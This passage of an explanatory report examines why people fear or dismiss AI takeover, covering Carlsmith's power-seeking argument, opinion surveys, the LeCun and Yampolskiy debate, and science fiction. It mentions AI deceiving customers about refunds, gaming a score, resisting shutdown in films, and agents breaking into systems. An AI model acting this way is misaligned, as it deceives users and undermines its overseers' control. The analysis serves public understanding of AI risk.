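| "It will act for itself" | A capable system may have the wrong goals, and power would help it achieve them | Consciousness and personal interests | How training could produce the wrong goals |
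| "It will turn on us" | Harming people could be useful to a system if they threaten its goals or compete with it for resources | Hostility | Peaceful ways to gain power, such as selling useful services |
| "We will lose control" | People will fail to correct misaligned systems, even after serious accidents | A sudden revolt | Earlier chances to notice the problem and fix it |
| "They are racing to build it" | Competition will lead some developers to use systems that may be unsafe | Recklessness on all sides | Honest mistakes about whether a system is safe |

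The additions make the popular claims easier to attack. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on them, and he says that the AI need not hate anyone.

The omission about training is more serious, because it leaves unexplained why developers can't just give an AGI good goals. One difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that developers can reward only what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Another is that they select systems by their behavior, without directly controlling the goals behind it.

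Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent by rewarding it whenever customers say they are satisfied. The agent might learn to solve customers' problems or to tell them whatever calms them down. Both habits earn good ratings in training, so the company can't tell from the ratings which one the agent has learned. The company may find out only when a customer's refund has gone missing and the agent promises that it's on its way.

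### Why some Americans disagreed in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organization Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 other Americans to explain their answers. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the replies of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and one reply could count toward several themes.

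| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What it rejects in Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Nothing |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Possibly the conclusion |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Possibly that powerful systems are coming by 2070 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | That safe systems are hard to build, or that people would lose power |
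| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Nothing |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% | That such systems are possible |

Few of these people rejected the argument at a clear step. Even those who denied that AI would cause extinction might have accepted Carlsmith's conclusion, since humanity could survive and still lose power permanently. Many others weren't worried because AI was weak in 2023. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Another said they had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and that we were still here 39 years later.

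People who thought AI incapable of harm often said that it had no consciousness or emotions, and so no reason to take over. Like many people who fear AGI, they assumed that a machine would need an inner life to be dangerous. About 30 people, fewer than 3% of everyone surveyed, said AI would stay under human control. Several of them believed that an AI can do only what someone has programmed it to do, which is untrue of systems that learn from training.

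The statement probably made "other priorities" a more common reason, because it prompted people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many replied that those were worse. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% compared with 28%), and many replies mentioned climate change.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Rethink Priorities recruited the respondents online and didn't weight the results to match the population. More importantly, it surveyed them in 2023, when the most advanced AI most people had seen was a chatbot. Someone who said then that AI wasn't a threat yet could have changed their mind since without abandoning any principle.

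### Tools and agents

AI experts disagree about some of the same steps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in the first tended to see future AI as a tool without goals of its own, to believe that we can always turn it off, and to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second tended to see AI more as an agent, to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many experts held views from both clusters. For instance, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstated them, so at least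 20% must have believed both.

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety, such as "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to say that future AI would be a tool without its own goals (29% compared with 41%).

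Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But worry about AI could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off, probably also made up a good part of the informed group. Only 23% of the experts, at most 26 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% represents about four people.

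The survey also tested whether information changes minds. Each expert read one of four texts, such as a warning by Stuart Russell or a news article that didn't mention AGI, and then answered the questions about risk again. Their answers changed too little to distinguish from chance. A single short reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the hope that skeptics would be persuaded if they knew the arguments.

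Experts also did not need to know the technical term to reach the conclusion. Although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These percentages may not hold for experts in general, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship he had attended.

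Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found the same division between tool and agent in 57 interviews they conducted with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They combined the interviews with an analysis of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. The interviewees disagreed about whether AI was a tool or more like a coworker, and about whether to slow it down or speed it up.

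Other researchers distinguish several kinds of autonomy, but the people in this study mostly placed AI on a single scale from tool to coworker. This could help explain why people who hear that a machine has only operational autonomy so readily imagine that it has plans of its own.

One interviewee, a researcher at a leading AI company, rejected both pictures. He described the systems as a "cacophony" of millions of personalities that probably had no overarching goal. If he is right, even a very capable system might never pursue power consistently enough to get it. The objection fits the chatbots of 2023 better than today's agents, some of which spent days pursuing a passing score in the Hugging Face incident.

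Some people never weigh the premises. Another interviewee told Anthis and colleagues that he stopped listening when he heard words like "catastrophic". Interviewees who did engage with moral questions tended to talk about either the benefits of AI or its risks, not both.

### Whether people would stop it in time

Some people accept that AI could develop dangerous goals but expect us to deal with the problem before the damage becomes permanent. This is a large part of the disagreement between Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Koçak and colleagues compared what the two men said in separate interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast.

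LeCun argued that superintelligence would emerge gradually, and that if an AI system tried to manipulate you, your own AI assistant would block it as a filter blocks spam. He added that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that advances spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, while the system kept changing itself. People can recover from a mistake in most software, but he said an existential risk allows no second chance.

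Koçak and colleagues traced the dispute to a few basic questions, such as whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a large number of good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. LeCun's appeal to history is weak on the second question, because people survived the first spam and then developed filters. Yampolskiy sets an extremely high standard by asking for a guarantee of safety. Nobody can guarantee that nuclear weapons will never destroy civilization either, but that doesn't make destruction 99% likely.

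Optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly disagree about the same question. When Koçak and colleagues paired the two sides' conclusions, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 26% for AI's effect on human relationships, where the two sides were often making different claims. But the researchers used language models to do the sorting and to fill in steps that speakers had left unstated. About three-quarters of all the conclusions relied on at least one such step, so some of the disagreements may result partly from what the models added.

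Carlsmith's position is between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. He gave humanity a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment even after AI had done $1 trillion of damage. Early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and societies have refrained from cloning humans. But progress might be too fast for people to learn from failures, or a careful company might fall behind rivals that skipped expensive precautions. Misaligned systems might also behave well for years, until other crises made it easier to take power.

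Swoboda and colleagues examine a related objection they call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, perhaps let it have weapons, and then fail to shut it down, and they could stop at each point. Some supporters add that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would depend on us, as we depend on plants for oxygen.

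Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might find other ways to get resources or manipulate the people in charge, so the best checkpoints come before it exists. That seems right, but racing threatens those early checkpoints most.

### Present harms and future dangers

The most common reply in Rethink Priorities' study, that other problems matter more, is compatible with all of Carlsmith's argument. Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Others want to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

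Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction objection down into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: it attracts investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The team is not neutral in this dispute, because one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

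They found little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

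This evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 looks more like the self-regulation critics had warned about. The worry that warnings attract investment may also have some merit. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can lose its second half as it spreads, and the first half may excite investors. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky, who wants to slow AI down, played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues did not measure how often warnings backfire.

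Even if talk of extinction did draw attention away from present harms, whether people should talk about it less would still depend on how likely and how bad the danger is, how much it would fall with further work, and what the same time or money could achieve elsewhere.

Suppose a legislature can pass only one AI law this year. It could ban biased hiring software, which would certainly help some people, or require safety tests for the most powerful models, which might prevent a disaster or do nothing. Someone who accepted all of Carlsmith's estimates could reasonably choose the hiring law if she thought the tests would be useless, and someone who put the risk at a tenth of his figure could choose the tests if she thought they would halve that risk.

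Swoboda and colleagues also consider the view that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness and greed, so we should work on those instead of superintelligence. They agree that many risks would shrink if people behaved better. But to know which failings matter most, we would have to study how a disaster might happen. For example, the companies in the two-player game made a disaster more likely by racing, even though they weren't careless or misinformed.

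Lawmakers often don't have to choose between present and future dangers, because making companies liable for harm or requiring outside audits could help with both. But some measures help with only one. Removing biased text from a model's training data would do little to stop a system from seeking power. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks, he objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might do just as much harm.

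## Where the fears come from: risk perception, fiction, experts and news

Many people were afraid of intelligent machines long before Carlsmith set out his six premises, so his argument can't have caused their fear. There are four common explanations for it. AGI may have the features that make any hazard frightening, people may have picked up the fear from films, experts may have persuaded them, or the news may have alarmed them. The best causal evidence is on experts' warnings. In experiments, these warnings change opinion only slightly. The evidence for the other explanations is mostly correlational or suggestive.

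### Dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control

In the 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied why the public feared some technologies much more than experts did. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and a group of experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, but the experts thought it much less dangerous.

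The experts' judgments closely matched the number of people each activity or technology killed in a year, while the other groups' judgments matched it only loosely. One reason is that the public also considered disastrous years. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

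Participants also rated each hazard on nine scales, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether they can think about it calmly or feel dread. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine. Across the 30 hazards, the public's judgments of risk rose with dread and with the chance that an accident would be fatal. The experts' judgments had no relation to any of the scales. Cars kill far more people than nuclear power, but *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that cars raised few of these concerns in a similar study of about 90 hazards.

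AGI is hard to place on these scales because researchers have rarely asked people about it. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that almost none of the surveys and experiments covered AGI. The table's scores for AGI are therefore informal. Its scores for cars are also informal, while those for nuclear power follow the ratings in *Rating the Risks*.

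| Feature | Car travel | Nuclear power | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | Rarely | Yes | Yes, for people who picture extinction |
| Unfamiliar | No | Yes | Yes, though chatbots are familiar |
| Involuntary | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, because nobody could opt out of its effects |
| Uncontrollable for the person at risk | Partly, since a driver can brake | Yes | Yes |
| Able to kill many people at once | No | Yes | Yes, if the worst forecasts are right |

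AGI looks much more like nuclear power than like a car. AGI has never killed anyone, so a person who judged it by deaths in an ordinary year would see no risk. Anyone who fears it must be thinking about how many people it could kill in a disastrous year.

Part of this explanation is circular, because saying that people dread AGI is close to saying that they fear it. The other features are more informative, but *Rating the Risks* only compared ratings of different hazards, so it can't show that changing one feature would change the fear. The experiment in which viewers learned that robots could disregard commands does provide some causal evidence that a lack of control matters, because those viewers saw robots as more threatening.

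The closest match for AI itself is *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), for which Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, on nine scales of the same kind. Together, the scales accounted for about 82% of the variation in how risky people thought things were. But this result is about risks in general, and a respondent who read "artificial intelligence" may have thought of a chatbot.

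Hussain and colleagues accounted for 91% of the variation by adding data on which words people associate with one another. So these associations carry information about perceived risk that the nine scales don't measure. Stories could be one source of the associations, but the study didn't test where they came from.

People who consider a technology risky also tend to consider it less useful, a pattern that *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as common across many fields. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens her job might therefore rate every danger from it higher, including extinction.

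Slovic's account, that unfamiliar hazards are more frightening, seems to conflict with the surveys in which Americans worried more about familiar harms, such as job loss, than about a rogue AI. But Slovic and his colleagues measured how risky a hazard seemed once someone had named it. Without that prompt, people most easily remember examples from their own lives.

### From Butler's letter to *The Terminator*

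In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day treat people the way people treat horses and dogs, which he thought was fairly well. This could happen without a war, he argued, because people already spent their lives looking after machines. He proposed destroying every machine immediately.

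The letter describes something closer to gradual disempowerment than to a robot uprising. The idea of a robot uprising became famous with *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor. In the play, a company mass-produces artificial workers and sells them worldwide, and governments buy them as soldiers. After a scientist secretly makes some of them more like humans, the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man.

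*R.U.R.* contains all three modern reasons for fearing AGI. The robots act for themselves, people lose control of them, and the company keeps producing them because its customers keep buying. But the robots rebel only after they gain something like human feelings, so the play is an early version of the popular argument more than of the safety researchers' argument, which doesn't require machines to have feelings.

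Some later films are closer to the researchers' version. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after it learns that two of them plan to disconnect it, and explains that they would have put the mission at risk. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American and Soviet defense computers join forces and take over the world. In *The Terminator* (1984), another military computer, Skynet, starts a nuclear war. According to the 1991 sequel, it did so when its operators tried to shut it down.

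These stories could resemble today's fears without having caused them, because filmmakers also choose subjects that already frighten their audiences. Fiction may have influenced researchers as well as the public, since Turing referred to Butler when he predicted that machines would take control.

For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of people in the UK about such stories. They described eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked respondents whether they had heard of each one and how they felt about it. Respondents were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. A quarter of them thought AI meant robots.

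Only two of the eight ideas, AI making life easier and AI extending life, caused more excitement than concern. Two other hopeful ideas worried people more than they excited them. This fits poorly with the theory that people are afraid because they have heard frightening stories, since some were uneasy even about stories meant to be pleasant. Many respondents also felt that they had no influence over how AI developed, and blamed the power of companies and governments. The survey shows that the stories are well known and unsettling, but it doesn't show that anyone would be calmer without them.

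Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing cause and effect in "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?" (2018), a study of American opinion on autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to these weapons, though that could simply reflect who watches such films. Young and Carpenter also reminded some participants of the films before asking for their views, which increased opposition only among the keenest science fiction fans. The study also asked only about weapons that pick their own targets, which are much narrower than an AGI.

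Films might even make the danger seem less serious. Someone who says "that's just *The Terminator*" usually means that the idea of an AI takeover is silly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and similar stories help people imagine losing control of AI, but also lead them to group an AI takeover with superhero villains.

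Experts still often blame fiction. Most of those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the technology. One complained that vivid scenarios about AGI are easy to talk about but aren't necessarily the greatest risk. These are opinions about what influences other people, so they add little to the evidence. It is plausible that films cause fear of AGI, but the evidence so far is only suggestive, and the one piece of experimental support comes from the debate over weapons.

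### Countries with different stories and experience

A 2007 study of attitudes to robots gives some reason to doubt that American films are the main cause. If they were, people in countries with friendlier fictional robots should be less afraid. Japan is the usual example of such a country, because its best-known fictional robot, Astro Boy, is a hero. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues questioned 467 people from seven countries and found that the Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative. People who had played with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, also had more positive attitudes. The samples were small, and about half of the participants came from online groups for Aibo fans.

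Attitudes to AI vary a lot between countries. In a Pew survey of 25 countries published in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. *The Terminator* is as easy to watch in South Korea as in Italy, so exposure to Hollywood films can't explain that gap by itself. South Korea's experience of getting rich through technology might explain it, but so might many other differences. Pew's question was about AI in daily life, and a person could be excited about that and still fear AGI.

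Dislike of machines that kill without orders is more widespread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and how much people controlled them. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries.

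We can't tell from this agreement whether its cause is a shared moral view or shared films. The agreement also had limits, since moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions did little to explain views on the other military uses. Those views depended more on whether people thought AI was beneficial.

In the same survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be less supportive. These people may have wanted their own country to have a dangerous technology before its enemies did. If so, fear of AI can encourage racing as well as calls to slow down. However, the data are correlational, and the researchers didn't ask people to explain their answers.

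None of these studies directly compares fears of AGI. Biały and colleagues found that 28% of the research they reviewed covered the United States, three times the share for any other country. In the ShopWise experiments, American participants thought a more independent app was less on its users' side, but Chinese participants did not. This is a real difference in how people reason about an AI system's autonomy, but the experiments concerned a shopping app, and nobody knows whether stories or experience produced the difference.

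### What experts' warnings change

Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause, published a more demanding statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

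The warnings from current and former Anthropic employees in September 2026 came from people who had helped build the technology. Listeners might find them more believable because the employees had little to gain commercially from saying that their own work could kill everyone, or might suspect the company of advertising how powerful its products are. Polls taken that month can't show which reaction was more common, because the warnings coincided with months of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems.

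Experiments are more informative. Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

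In studies by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. This is causal evidence that warnings can raise fear, but the effect is small, and the researchers measured it right after participants read the headlines.

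Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily have produced. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

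Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because one of them is a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps they rated the catastrophe lower than they otherwise would have because they doubted it would happen. Zhang and Dafoe suspected the same of their own respondents.

The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people can only worry so much, so that fearing extinction more must mean fearing bias less. They can't show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings could still affect which research gets funded, whose expertise counts and what regulators pay attention to.

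Repeated warnings may also affect people differently than a few headlines do. Trippenbach and colleagues mention election research, going back to the 1940s, in which people relied heavily on conversations with well-informed friends and neighbors. If the same is true of AI, an expert's statement might persuade a few attentive people first and reach everyone else through them over months or years, too slowly for a ten-minute experiment to detect.

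Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that extinction warnings have had much effect. They tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They also found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. But news stories in August 2025 about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a jump in searches for "AI regulation".

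The team suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Psychologists have found each of these tendencies in other settings, but the message test shows only which messages worked, not why. The team are also campaigners looking for messages that get people to act, and a message can fail to do that but still convince people that the danger is real. The team's evidence predates the warnings of September 2026.

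*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios and found a similar pattern in the two groups' relative ratings. However, voters considered misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, more likely and more damaging than experts did. This broad agreement contrasts with the split over nuclear power in *Rating the Risks*. It could mean that voters can judge which dangers matter most without experts, that they have listened to experts, or that both groups have absorbed the same news and films.

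### Thirty years of news

In "Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied how *The New York Times* covered AI between 1986 and 2016. They had people read paragraphs that mentioned AI and record whether each was optimistic or pessimistic and which hopes and fears it contained. Coverage increased sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on work became more common in the later years, as did hopes for its use in health care.

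Despite its title, the study measured what one newspaper printed, not what the public thought. The articles might have made readers more worried, or journalists might have written about control because their readers and sources were already worried about it. The study also ended more than six years before ChatGPT was released. But it does show that fear of losing control of AI was growing in mainstream news well before most people had used a chatbot.

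Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that an event experts consider minor can cause great public concern, because the response depends on psychological, social and cultural processes as well as the harm itself. These processes can strengthen or weaken the response. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but many Americans took it as a sign that the industry couldn't control its reactors. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could have had a similar effect, because they also did limited damage and raised doubts about control.

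### Opinion from 2023 to 2026

American opinion of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, returning to roughly where it was in 2023. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That year, 52% thought it did equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% thought it did more good than harm.

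Adults under 30 became more negative about AI than they had been before. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In 2026, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 62% a year earlier. Job worries may explain some of the change in attitudes, but Gallup measured both at the same time and can't show that one caused the other.

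More people also said they were knowledgeable about AI in 2026 than in 2024 (70% compared with 64%). If people disliked AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, their attitudes should have improved as they got used to it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* likewise found no improvement in Americans' views of AI science between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI. Their strongest concern was unintended consequences. This evidence weakens the idea that fear of AI is just a reaction to something new, although AGI would still be new to everyone.

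The Quinnipiac University Poll found a higher share of pessimists than Gallup, partly because it didn't offer "equal amounts" as an answer. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected more good fell by four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven. Much of the net increase in pessimism may therefore have come from people making up their minds.

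That rise came before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so it can't have been a response to it. After a summer of similar incidents, the September figure was 53%, two points lower than in March. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's margin was about the same, the margin for the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of almost seven points to a rise of almost three.

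The two polls make it unlikely that the incidents caused another jump of 11 points on this question. They can't rule out a small rise, or a larger one offset by some other change. For example, some people might have become more worried about rogue agents while others found AI more useful at work. Without a similar group of Americans who never heard about the incidents, nobody can tell what the figure would have been if the incidents hadn't happened.

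The wording matters even more, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a break-in at a company's servers doesn't change that for most people. A better test would have been to ask the same people in March and September how likely they thought humans were to lose control of AI, and whether they had heard about the break-ins.
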